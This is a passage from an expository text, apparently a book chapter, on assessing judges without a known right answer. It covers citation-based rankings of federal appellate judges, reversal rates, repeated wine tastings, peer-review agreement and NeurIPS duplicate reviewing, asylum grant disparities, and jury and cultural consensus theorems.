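Choi and Gulati combined this count with "invocations", in which a later court names an opinion's author to add authority to a point. Posner had 176 invocations, Easterbrook had 103, and no other judge had more than 23. They took the logarithms of both counts, which shrinks huge leads. They reasoned that judges can look up any opinion for free, so one that is only slightly better than its rivals may get nearly all the citations, and may then gain more because it is well known.

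The third measure was independence. Choi and Gulati looked at the colleagues whom a judge opposed in her dissents and concurrences, and used the party of the president who appointed each colleague as a rough guide to that colleague's politics:

independence = (share of her opposing opinions aimed at judges of her own party) − (share expected from the makeup of her court)

Posner was a Republican appointee, as were 75 percent of the judges he sat with. If he had aimed only half of his opposing opinions at Republican appointees, he would have scored 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, a sign of siding with his own party. He actually scored 0.019, and a score near zero is best. Carl Stewart of the Fifth Circuit scored −0.017, which looks just as good, but he had written only two dissents and concurrences combined in three years.

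Finally, Choi and Gulati rescaled the three measures to give them the same spread, and added them up:

score = x · productivity + y · quality − z · |independence|, where x + y + z = 1

The vertical bars mean that a judge loses points for being far from zero in either direction. Since people disagree about how much each quality matters, Choi and Gulati tried nineteen sets of weights on the judges under 65. Posner came first under every set except the one that counted only independence, where David Ebel of the Tenth Circuit came first. Easterbrook usually came second.

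Without those two, the winner depended on the weights. Scores at the bottom were so close that adjusting the weights slightly changed which judges were on the list. The tournament therefore identified two extraordinary records but was much less informative about the other judges.

The numbers for the D.C. Circuit in Washington should also be read with caution. The court hears an unusual number of cases about federal agencies, which judges elsewhere have less reason to cite, and this may explain its low citation counts. All eight of its judges finished in the lower half, including Merrick Garland, whom President Obama later nominated to the Supreme Court. Choi and Gulati wondered whether presidents rely too much on that court when they look for justices.

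### The judges of Trump's first term

Two decades later, in *How Different Are the Trump Judges?*, Choi and Gulati (2025) applied their measures to Donald Trump's first-term judges. Trump had promised judges who would rule his way on guns, religion and abortion. Choi and Gulati reasoned that these demands might have shrunk the pool of candidates and so led to weaker judges.

The study compared 77 appellate judges who were 55 or younger in 2020, young enough to be hoping for a Supreme Court seat. Trump had appointed 43 of them, or 56 percent. The study covered January 2020 to June 2023, and its results are reported in *Trump Judges Are High-Performing ‘Mavericks,’ New Study Claims*, an interview-based article by the legal journalist David Lat, and in ABA Journal's *Trump-appointed appeals judges are 'superstars' based on 3 measures, study says*. If the measures were unrelated to who appointed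 a judge, we would expect five or six Trump appointees in each top ten.

| Measure | Trump appointees at the top |
|---|---|
| Opinions published, adjusted for circuit | 9 of 11 (because of a tie) |
| Citations from outside the circuit | 9 of 10 |
| Number of concurrences and dissents | 8 of 10 |
| Least partisan in their dissents | 7 of 10 |

James Ho of the Fifth Circuit did best when Choi and Gulati combined the measures. Gulati told Lat that he was no fan of Trump and that the results were "not what we expected". Choi was most surprised by the figures on independence, because he had expected to find more bias.

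The abstract became more modest between versions. The 2024 draft's abstract, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reported that Trump's judges "outperform other judges". The published abstract reports that they "do not underperform", and adds that one might even say they exceed expectations. It also includes the caveat that there was less data on President Biden's appointees, who were new to the job. After gathering more data, Choi and Gulati (2026) concluded in *Trump v. Biden Judges* that Trump's judges "continue to dominate" Biden's.

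The result on independence is the hardest to interpret. Lat asked whether some of Trump's appointees might look like mavericks because they dissent from other Republican appointees in a more conservative direction, and Choi and Gulati agreed this was possible. In the NYU Law interview *Judging the judges*, Choi also described separate studies in which he and Gulati found that Trump's judges systematically ruled in favor of gun rights and religion, in particular Christianity but not Islam. So a judge can be very independent of his colleagues and still rule the way the president who appointed him had promised.

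The influence scores partly reflect luck. In the follow-up study, the opinion with the most outside citations was the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Rahimi*, which struck down a federal ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders. *Trump Judges Dominate Biden Judges in Performance* (2025), a hostile column on the legal news site Above the Law, quotes Choi and Gulati's suggestion that the citations may be due more to the random assignment of a hot topic than to the judge. The column also argues that a court can create such topics by attacking settled law, because courts elsewhere must then discuss its decisions.

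### Do other citation rankings agree?

Choi and Gulati built on a 1998 study by William Landes, Lawrence Lessig and Michael Solimine, who had also counted citations of federal appellate judges. Landes and his co-authors used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to allow for each judge's court and length of service. They also found that the judges who wrote the most opinions tended to get more citations per opinion. Choi and Gulati note that judges on the First and Seventh Circuits did especially well in both studies.

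Different citation counts within the tournament agree fairly well too. Judges' total outside citations had a correlation of 0.83 with their citations in law reviews and other periodicals, but only 0.59 with their Supreme Court citations. The average judge had fewer than four Supreme Court citations, so a few cases could make a big difference. The agreement between counts is only weak evidence that they are valid, because opinions on controversial subjects could raise all of them.

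Robert Anderson, another law professor, tried to separate approval from attention. In 2011 he ranked 383 federal appellate judges who served between 1960 and 2008 by the mix of positive and negative citations they received. His ranking was very different from the earlier ones.

Choi and Gulati wanted to know whether outrageous opinions were driving the citation counts, so they compared the ten judges whose top twenty opinions were cited most with eleven judges near the middle. On average, 8.9 percent of the leading group's citations were negative, compared with 10.6 percent for the middle group. The difference was not statistically significant, so outrage evidently didn't explain the leaders' success. But in a ranking of those 21 judges from the lowest share of negative citations to the highest, Posner comes 17th and Easterbrook 18th. Paul Kelly of the Tenth Circuit comes first, with 3.4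 percent.

The citation record does not establish that Kelly was the better judge, because a court that cites a decision negatively may itself be wrong. A judge who takes on unsettled questions will also meet more disagreement than one who mostly applies settled rules, so Anderson's method may reward caution even though it removes the reward for notoriety.

### Reversal rates

Reversals look more like an answer key, since a higher court has examined the decision and rejected it. But how two judges compare can depend on whether their reversals are measured against appeals or against all decisions. Suppose a trial judge makes 100 decisions, the losing parties appeal 10, and the higher court reverses 4. Her reversal rate is 40 percent of appeals but only 4 percent of decisions. A second judge also makes 100 decisions, but has 25 appealed and 5 reversed. His rate is 20 percent of appeals and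 5 percent of decisions, so he looks better than her by the first measure and worse by the second.

Neither percentage is an error rate. Most losing parties never appeal, because they can't afford it, have settled, or think they would lose, and some of the decisions they accept are wrong. A judge who explains her decisions clearly might even raise her reversal rate per appeal, because she persuades people with hopeless cases not to appeal, and the higher court then hears only the close ones.

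In a 2009 study, Theodore Eisenberg and Michael Heise followed 8,038 civil trials in 46 large American counties and found 549 completed appeals, fewer than 7 percent of the trials. Reversal rates depended heavily on which side appealed. Appellate courts reversed 41.5 percent of the trials that defendants appealed, but only 21.5 percent of those that plaintiffs appealed. Defendants may have brought stronger appeals, or appellate judges may have suspected trial courts of being too generous to plaintiffs. Either way, a trial judge who mostly sees plaintiffs win can expect a higher reversal rate than an equally good colleague who mostly sees defendants win.

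Appellate courts usually defer to a trial judge about which witness to believe, but they decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge who hears many disputes over witness credibility is therefore less likely to be reversed than one who hears many over new statutes.

Reversals also reflect the higher court's own leanings. If it gains a few members who read criminal statutes narrowly, it will start to reverse lower judges who read them broadly, even though those judges are ruling as they did before. Supreme Court reversals are even harder to interpret because the Court picks nearly all of its cases, often to settle a disagreement between circuits, and in most years it reverses well over half of the decisions it reviews. It reversed *Rahimi* by eight votes to one in 2024, so the same opinion raises its author's score for influence but would lower the author's score in a ranking based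 on reversals.

Small numbers of appeals make reversal rates unreliable even if all the judges hear similar cases. Suppose every judge on a court has the same 30 percent chance of reversal in any appeal. If each judge has ten appeals, about 35 percent of the judges will have four or more reversals by luck alone.

### Do citations go up when judges do better work?

The economists Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod found a way to test citation counts without deciding which opinions are good. If citations partly measure the quality of a judge's work, they should rise when her working conditions improve and fall when something distracts her. American states have changed how much time their supreme court judges have, how those judges win and keep their seats, and when they must retire.

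In a 2015 paper, Ash and MacLeod studied all 1,636 judges who served on state supreme courts from 1947 to 1994. Judges under less time pressure wrote better-researched opinions, which later judges cited more often. Judges performed worse when facing an election, presumably because campaigning took time away from their cases. In later work, Ash and MacLeod found that judges chosen through nonpartisan elections or merit commissions received more citations than those chosen through partisan elections. They also found that courts published more opinions and received more citations after their states introduced a mandatory retirement age.

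Opinions attract more citations when their authors have more time, and fame and luck can't easily explain why. That makes this finding better evidence for citation counts than the agreement between rankings. It doesn't show exactly why extra time raises citations. A judge with an extra month may reason better, or she may just write a longer opinion that covers more points for others to cite. The findings are also averages over many judges, so they don't show that a judge with 700 citations is better than a colleague with 500, since the two may have had very different cases.

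### Writing for the ranking

Critics of the tournament also worried about its effect on judges. In *Judging the Tournament* (2005), Jay Bybee, himself a federal appellate judge, and Thomas Miles questioned the accuracy of each measure, but their other objections would apply even if the measures were accurate. They feared that judges would "judge to the test", attending to their scores instead of the case in front of them.

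Choi and Gulati had anticipated this in their 2004 paper. They argued that a combined score limits the damage, because a judge who spends weeks polishing an opinion to attract citations will have less time to write others, and her output score will fall. They admitted that some judges would still behave strategically, but said that judges who want promotion already have political reasons to do so. They were concerned with whether the tournament would make the problem worse.

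This answers the worry about citations better than the worry about separate opinions. Above the Law suggests evaluating a measure by asking how someone would cheat on it. Here, a judge could write a concurrence or dissent in every case and focus her majority opinions on conflicts between circuits. The Trump study counts each separate opinion toward output and again toward independence, so the combined score encourages the first tactic. ABA Journal reports that Choi and Gulati noticed some of Trump's appointees had begun writing concurrences to their own majority opinions. This doesn't prove that anyone was trying to rank higher, since ambitious judges may write such opinions to impress a president, and others may write them because they have something to add.

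Bybee and Miles also doubted that a tournament winner would do well on the Supreme Court. In a 2005 article, the law professor James Brudney applied the tournament's criteria to the appellate records of Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun, who joined the Supreme Court within about a year of each other. He concluded that the criteria were a poor guide to their later careers, though two justices are a small sample. Choi and Gulati had conceded in 2004 that nobody had shown their measures to predict success on the Court, and suggested comparing justices across several decades. Alito was among the best on independence in their 1998–2000 data, but Lat notes that critics of his work as a justice have called him insufficiently independent of the Republican Party.

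Lee Epstein, Jack Knight and Andrew Martin raised a different concern in 2003, before the tournament appeared. They argued that presidents had come to choose nearly all justices from the federal appellate bench, and that the Court was losing the benefit of people with other careers. A tournament open only to appellate judges would strengthen that habit. It would have excluded Earl Warren, who was governor of California when he became chief justice and had never been a judge. Choi and Gulati took the habit as given, without defending it, and suggested that later studies could include state judges.

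Their general defense was that the tournament had a modest purpose. A president could still nominate the judge in 42nd place, but he would have to explain why, and the explanation might reveal that he cared about her politics. The measures can serve this purpose even if they are crude. Gulati went further, telling Lat that the things one can measure about a judge may well correlate with the things one can't, just as punctuality in an office may be a sign of other good habits. The rankings depend on this correlation, but they include no test of it.

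### When court records can rank judges

Court records can support a comparison between judges only if the judges had similar cases. Random assignment within a court helps make their cases similar. It helps less with citations, because the senior judge in the majority usually decides who writes the opinion. Comparisons between courts need adjustments, and Posner's results show that different reasonable adjustments can produce different rankings.

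Citations by later courts also count as evidence only if those courts exercise their own judgment. Ten courts that merely copy a citation from an earlier court add no evidence to that court's, just as the followers of Goldman's guru add none to the guru's. The assessor should also find out whether the citing judges are political allies of the opinion's author, and what they cited the opinion for.

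Anyone using reversals to assess judges needs to know which decisions nobody appealed and why, and needs enough appeals per judge to rule out luck. They should also compare judges under the same higher court in the same years. Older records, such as those from 1998, have the advantage that judges weren't writing to score well in Choi and Gulati's tournament, whose rules a judge writing in 2022 could have read.

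Finally, a proxy such as citation counts should be checked against a different kind of measure. Choi and Gulati mention a 2002 study in which Robert West compared citation counts for articles on addiction with experts' independent ratings of the same articles. He found no correlation, though citations varied with geographic region. A similar study of judicial opinions would ask experienced lawyers to rate the reasoning in each opinion without knowing who wrote it or how often other courts had cited it. The ratings would show whether opinions that careful readers consider good are also cited more often, though they would not be ground truth.

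## Repeated and duplicated judgments: wine, peer review and asylum cases

Choi and Gulati could compare judges only roughly, because no two judges had the same set of cases. A wine competition or a scientific conference can avoid this problem by giving the same item to one judge several times, or to two judges who don't know about each other. Any difference between the verdicts must then come from the judges or their circumstances, and it can be measured without knowing which verdict was right.

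### The same wine three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a winery in California, wondered how a wine could win gold at one competition and nothing at others. Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards* recounts how he persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him study how consistent its judges were.

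*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports how consistently judges scored the same wine from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight (a series of wines served together) of 30 glasses. Three of the glasses came from the same bottle, so differences between bottles couldn't explain differences in their scores. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10 percent of them scored all three identical glasses within one medal group, such as silver. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. Judges were more consistent on wines they disliked.

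Some of the successful judges may have been lucky. If a judge chose between gold, silver, bronze and no medal at random, with equal chances, she would give three identical glasses the same result about 6 percent of the time. The fair would need to test her again before calling her reliable.

Hodgson also concluded that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine. His analysis could show that a panel's scores depended on which wine was in the glass, but not that they depended on quality, because a panel that always preferred the sweetest wine would also have passed.

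Judges did better in the four tastings with repeated wines examined in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017). Few judges were perfectly consistent, but the judges' ratings of a repeated wine were closer together than random ratings would be. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds within two.

Gawell and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, studied 571 tasters, mostly winemakers, who took an Australian course over 15 years. The tasters knew they were being tested, but not which wines were repeats. When they scored the wines again, two thirds put the reds in a significantly similar order, and half did so for the whites. This is an easier test than Hodgson's, since a taster can pass it while giving every wine two points more the second time.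 Gawell and Godden found that most tasters weren't achieving consistency by giving every wine nearly the same score. They suspected that tasters did better with reds because they used the color as a cue.

Ashton's *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) treated both reliability and agreement with other judges as necessary for expertise in wine judging. It compared wine judges with professionals in six other fields, including medicine and auditing, and found that the wine judges were, on average, less reliable and agreed less with one another. The case for requiring reliability seems stronger than the case for requiring agreement. Two tasters may disagree about oaky wines for years because only one of them likes oak, and Hume would have called some differences of this kind blameless. He would have had more trouble excusing a taster who judged the same bottle differently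 within an hour.

This matters for tests that use only agreement between judges. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) used correlations to rate 54 judges who had scored 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings had a strong positive correlation with one another, but about 10 percent of the judges gave ratings that looked no different from random ones. Some of those judges may have been guessing and others may have had consistent but unusual tastes, and serving them the same wine more than once could show which.

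In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) examined 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions. Of these, 47 percent won at least one gold medal, but 84 percent of the gold medalists also won no award in at least one other competition. Winning gold at one competition didn't make a wine any more likely to win gold at another.

### Correcting agreement for chance

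Two editors who reject most manuscripts will often agree even if they choose at random. The usual correction is *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors read the same 100 papers. Each accepts 20, and they both accept 8. Then each accepts 12 that the other rejects, and they both reject the remaining 68, so they agree on 8 + 68 = 76 papers. If they had chosen their 20 papers independently and at random, they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent on average. The editors therefore agreed on 8 more papers than expected by chance, out of a possible 32 more. Kappa is that fraction, (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

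Real reviewers do a little worse than these editors. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. Even that may be too high. Among the studies they could analyze further, those with few manuscripts tended to report more agreement, probably because journals are reluctant to publish small studies with weak results. Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed no more than those in the social sciences.

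Good reviewers can still have a low kappa. An editor may deliberately choose one reviewer who knows the statistics and another who knows the field's history, and they will notice different faults. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who think very high agreement is a bad sign, because it suggests that some reviewers are redundant.

Reviewers also disagree when they answer the same narrow question. *Structured peer review* compared reviewers' answers about 107 manuscripts in a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals. Reviewers agreed at least partly 72 percent of the time on the manuscript's flow and structure, but only 52 percent of the time on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described. These figures include agreement by chance.

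It is also hard to predict which reviewers will disagree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders, looking at factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but most of the effects were small.

### Two committees for one conference

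In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the program at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed both reviews. Both committees accepted 22 of them, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

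Submissions then grew more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, tested this by repeating the experiment with 882 papers in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of them, compared with the 35.1 percent expected from random choices. As before, about half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6 percent) were rejected by the other, so reviewing was about as noisy as it had been. Kappa works out at roughly one third in both years, about twice the average for pairs of journal reviewers, presumably because each committee combined several opinions.

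The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They were better at recognizing weak papers, much as Hodgson's judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they looked up the 2014 submissions seven years later. Rejected papers they could trace tended to have somewhat more citations if their review scores were higher (a correlation of 0.22), but there was no significant relationship among accepted papers. This is partly to be expected, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and so vary less. Citations are also only a proxy for quality.

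To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts: a quality that all the paper's reviewers saw, the reviewer's general leniency, and her personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared part and the personal part each explained about half of the variation. The shared part, which they call "objective", measures only what reviewers have in common. If every reviewer overrated papers with difficult mathematics, that prejudice would count as objective quality.

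In 2021 the organizers asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split. In 48 percent of responses, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee, and in 7 percent they said the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had made a plain mistake by missing an incorrect proof that the other had found. The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper better.

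Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The two sets still agreed on about 96 percent of the papers, because they left almost all of them unflagged. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.11.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* objects to this use of kappa and recommends alternative statistics, which make reviewers at one German medical journal look much more reliable. The objection has some force, because kappa can be very low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. But the few papers that somebody flagged matter most for judging whether reviewers can spot an ethical problem, and the committees mostly disagreed about those papers.

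### Grading the same exams again

The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes how the law professor Eric Posner and a research assistant gave ChatGPT the answers to a large contracts exam that Posner had already graded. Its grades correlated very highly with his, though he had given it little guidance. He and a team of professors then tested this on exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporate law. The correlations were high on all of them, and some were nearly as high as those between a professor's original grades and the grades the same professor gave when rereading the answers later.

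A professor's agreement with herself is a sensible benchmark for a machine grader. If she changes many of her grades on rereading, we can't treat every difference between her and the machine as the machine's error. But a high correlation can hide a difference in severity, since lowering every grade by five points leaves the correlation unchanged.

Posner thinks that exams have a range of reasonable grades and no objectively correct one. He expects AI to be "more consistent and therefore fair" because it doesn't get tired. It may well be more consistent, but that isn't enough to make it fair, since a program that rewards long answers will reward them just as much on the last exam as on the first. A detailed grading guide can bring the professor's and the machine's grades closer together, but Posner concedes that it also leaves less room to reward a good answer that nobody expected. He proposes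 using the machine to find exams that deserve a second look, which avoids most of these problems.

### Asylum cases and the luck of the draw

A court can't secretly hear the same asylum case twice, but immigration courts in the United States assign most cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, judges in the same courthouse should get about the same share of strong and weak claims, so large differences in how often they grant asylum must come mainly from the judges.

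*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, along with decisions at other stages of the asylum process. Colombians in Miami had a 5 percent chance of asylum before one judge and 88 percent before another in the same building. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous jobs, which have nothing to do with whether a refugee is in danger. TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* shows a similar gap in New York, where 34 judges' denial rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 7.3 to 92.8 percent.

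The legal scholar Joshua Fischman worked out what we can infer from such rates. If two judges with comparable cases grant asylum at rates a and b, they would disagree in at least |a − b| of the cases, and might disagree in many more. For example, two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree about every case or about none. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014), Fischman used such limits to draw conclusions about errors without deciding what the law requires in any particular case.

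Suppose one judge grants 80 percent of her cases and another grants 30 percent. Assume that the right-answer thesis is true of these cases, so that each applicant either should or shouldn't get asylum. Let q be the share who should. Then

- the first judge is wrong in at least |0.80 − q| of her cases;
- the second judge is wrong in at least |0.30 − q| of his.

These two numbers add up to at least 0.50 whatever q is, so the judges' average error rate is at least 25 percent if they have equal caseloads.

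The bound doesn't show which judge is worse. If 80 percent of applicants deserve asylum, the first judge may be perfect, while the second is wrong at least half the time. If 30 percent deserve it, their positions are reversed. Both may also be wrong much more often than the bound implies, since a judge can grant asylum to the correct number of applicants and still choose the wrong ones.

The result also depends on each case having one right answer. If half of the cases could lawfully go either way, the stricter judge might refuse them all and the more generous judge grant them all, without either making a mistake. In a conference draft of the article, Fischman applied this reasoning to 2,593 Chinese asylum cases in New York in 2003, where judges' grant rates ran from 2 to 89 percent. If every case had one right answer, the judges got at least 20 percent wrong, but if they made no mistakes,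 at least 84 percent of the cases could lawfully have gone either way. The second possibility is hard to believe, because many asylum cases depend on whether the applicant is telling the truth about being persecuted. Even if Hart was right about gaps in the law, it seems much more likely that the judges made a substantial number of mistakes.

Approval rates alone can miss a lot of disagreement between judges. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, uses the fact that appeals pass through more than one stage to estimate that judges disagree on at least 17 percent of them, although judges approve only 14 percent on average. The study also finds that judges differ in more than leniency. A strict judge may approve an appeal that a generous colleague would refuse, so two judges with the same approval rate may approve different people.

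### Why consistency is not enough

If there is a correct verdict on a wine, a judge who gives it a gold medal once and nothing the next time is wrong at least once. Even if there isn't, a buyer learns very little about the wine from her medals. So repeated tests can give us good reason to drop a judge, even without an answer key. We should be more forgiving of inconsistency on borderline items, and a somewhat erratic judge may still be useful on a panel, where other people's scores can balance hers. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores made the ratings of red wines more consistent.

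Passing the test proves much less than failing it, since a taster who marks down every wine with a screw cap would also pass. Fischman imagines a court where two judges decide every case in the same wrong way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate.

This is why making judges agree can be risky. A quota for asylum grants would bring judges' grant rates closer together, but it might force a good judge to turn away people with valid claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas and recommended better training and stronger appellate review. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who wrote a reply to their study, also warned against drastic responses, according to *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* from Washington University in St. Louis.

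### Running a fair test

A judge who recognizes a repeated item can repeat her earlier verdict. Hodgson could hide three identical glasses among 30, but an editor will probably remember a manuscript, so a conference needs a second committee that doesn't know about the first. The conditions for each judgment should also be as similar as possible. A light wine may taste thin after a heavy one, and a change in the taster's verdict would then be due to the order of the glasses as well as her unreliability.

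A judge's consistency also depends on which wines are tested. Almost anybody can reliably tell vinegar from good wine, while excellent tasters may struggle to rank ten nearly identical bottles. A competition should test its judges on wines about as varied as those they usually rate, and often enough to rule out luck. It should also check that they give different scores to different wines, because a judge who gives every wine a silver medal is perfectly consistent but hasn't distinguished between them.

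Asylum studies need a record of the cases that end without a ruling, as well as random assignment and enough cases per judge. Fischman found that New York applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw their claims when they were assigned a judge who rarely granted asylum. If he had left those cases out, the remaining ones would not have fairly represented the cases each judge received.

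## When agreement among judges is evidence that they are right

If ten tasters in separate rooms all pick the same wine out of thirty, they probably didn't agree by luck. The wine may have been the best, but it may just have been the sweetest, or the tasters may all have studied under a teacher who loved that grape. Mathematicians, anthropologists and psychologists have devised several ways to infer correctness from agreement. Without an answer key, each method relies on an assumption about why judges agree.

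### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first *jury theorem* in 1785. It applies to a group that votes on a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, and it has two assumptions:

- *Competence*: every judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- *Independence*: learning that one judge is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

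If both hold, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's (counting only odd-numbered groups, which can't tie). As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

With eleven judges, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability of that is

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed over k = 6, 7, ..., 11,

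where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 percent. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding judges makes things worse. The votes can't tell us which kind of panel we have, because both kinds split seven to four equally often.

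The assumption that all judges are equally good also matters. Suppose one judge is right 90 percent of the time, and we add two who are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority of the three is right only about 79 percent of the time, so we'd have done better to ask the first judge alone. But without an answer key, we may not know which judge is best.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops judges from influencing one another's votes but doesn't make those votes independent in the sense the theorem needs. Judges who never meet may still have heard the same witness, read the same textbooks or sat in the same hot room. If the witness lied convincingly, they will tend to make the same mistake.

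Suppose our eleven judges follow a single shared cue in half of their cases, such as the view of a famous treatise, and the treatise is right 60 percent of the time. In the other half they judge independently, as before. Their majority is then right in

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68

of all cases, down from 0.75. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time, so testing the judges one by one would not reveal the change. If they followed the treatise in every case, all eleven together would be no better than one.

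If we consider only cases in which the shared influences on judges are the same, such as cases with a particular kind of witness, the judges' remaining mistakes may well be independent. But in some of these groups of cases, the witnesses will be convincing liars and most judges will be wrong, which violates the competence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

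The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem that allows for misleading cases, provided that favorable ones are more common. Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer in 80 percent of cases, and each judge is then right 70 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent it misleads, and each judge is right only 30 percent of the time. A single judge would be right 62 percent of the time overall, and a majority vote of eleven judges about 75 percent. Even a million judges would be right only about 80 percent of the time, because adding judges cancels out individual errors but doesn't correct evidence that misleads everyone.

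All these theorems require a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. They don't require moral realism, since a constructivist can use them too if whatever makes a moral answer correct was in place before the judges voted. They don't apply to the style guide editor's ruling on a hyphen, because the ruling itself determines which answer is correct.

### Estimating competence from agreement

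We can use Condorcet's theorem to work out how accurate a panel is only if we already know how accurate its members are. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, found a way to estimate each member's accuracy from the panel's answers alone. They meant it for anthropologists, whose informants often disagree about their own culture. Their *cultural consensus theory* is based on the idea that people who know a subject agree about it more than people who are guessing. Tennis players, for example, agree about the rules of tennis more than people who have never played.

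The theory defines a judge's competence D as the share of questions to which she knows the answer. When she doesn't know, she guesses, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A judge with a competence of 0.8 is therefore right on 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 90 percent of the questions.

Two judges, i and j, are certain to match if both know the answer. If at least one of them is guessing, they match half the time. So

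P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2,

which rearranges to

2 · P(match) − 1 = DᵢDⱼ.

The left side of the equation is the two judges' agreement, corrected for guessing. It is 0 for two people tossing coins and 1 for two people who always give the same answer. This corrected agreement equals the product of the judges' competences.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each answer 100 questions. Ann and Ben agree on 78, Ann and Cara on 74, and Ben and Cara on 71. The corrected agreements are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Multiplying the two that involve Ann and dividing by the third leaves only her competence, squared:

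(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64.

Ann's competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Ben's 0.7 and Cara's 0.6. We have ranked all three without looking at a single correct answer.

After estimating each judge's competence, Romney and colleagues work out the most probable answers by giving better judges more weight. A judge with a competence of 0.8 is right nine times for every time she is wrong, and a judge with a competence of 0.2 is right three times for every two times she is wrong. If these two disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the better judge is right.

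Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one, because most of the students believed that Burton, not Kirk Douglas, was the star of the film *Spartacus*. With only four of the students, two of whom did rather badly on the test, the method still got 37 of the 40 answers right.

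The method assumes that each question has one correct answer for everybody, that the judges answer independently once that answer is fixed, and that each judge's competence is the same across all the questions. Testing these assumptions takes at least four judges. Three give three equations for three unknowns, but four give six equations for four unknowns, so their agreements can fail to fit. Romney and colleagues check whether a single underlying factor explains most of the agreement and whether every judge scores positively on it. They also warn that the assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between judges is much below 0.3. Journal reviewers, with an average kappa of 0.17, would be unlikely to reach that level.

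This check revealed a problem in data from Guatemala, where townspeople had sorted 27 diseases in two ways. They agreed strongly about which diseases were contagious. When they sorted the diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, no single factor stood out, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no shared beliefs on the subject.

The contagion data passed the check, but 17 of the 24 informants wrongly said that polio was not contagious. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method to find out how polio spreads, though not for an anthropologist who wants to know what people in the town believe.

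### One school, one shared error

The equations for Ann, Ben and Cara have a second solution, in which their competences are −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6. People with these competences would believe wrong answers and be right on only 10, 15 and 20 percent of the questions, but they would agree with one another exactly as often as the good judges do. Romney and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that nobody's competence is negative, which is reasonable for a quiz but harder to defend where a whole profession may have been taught something false.

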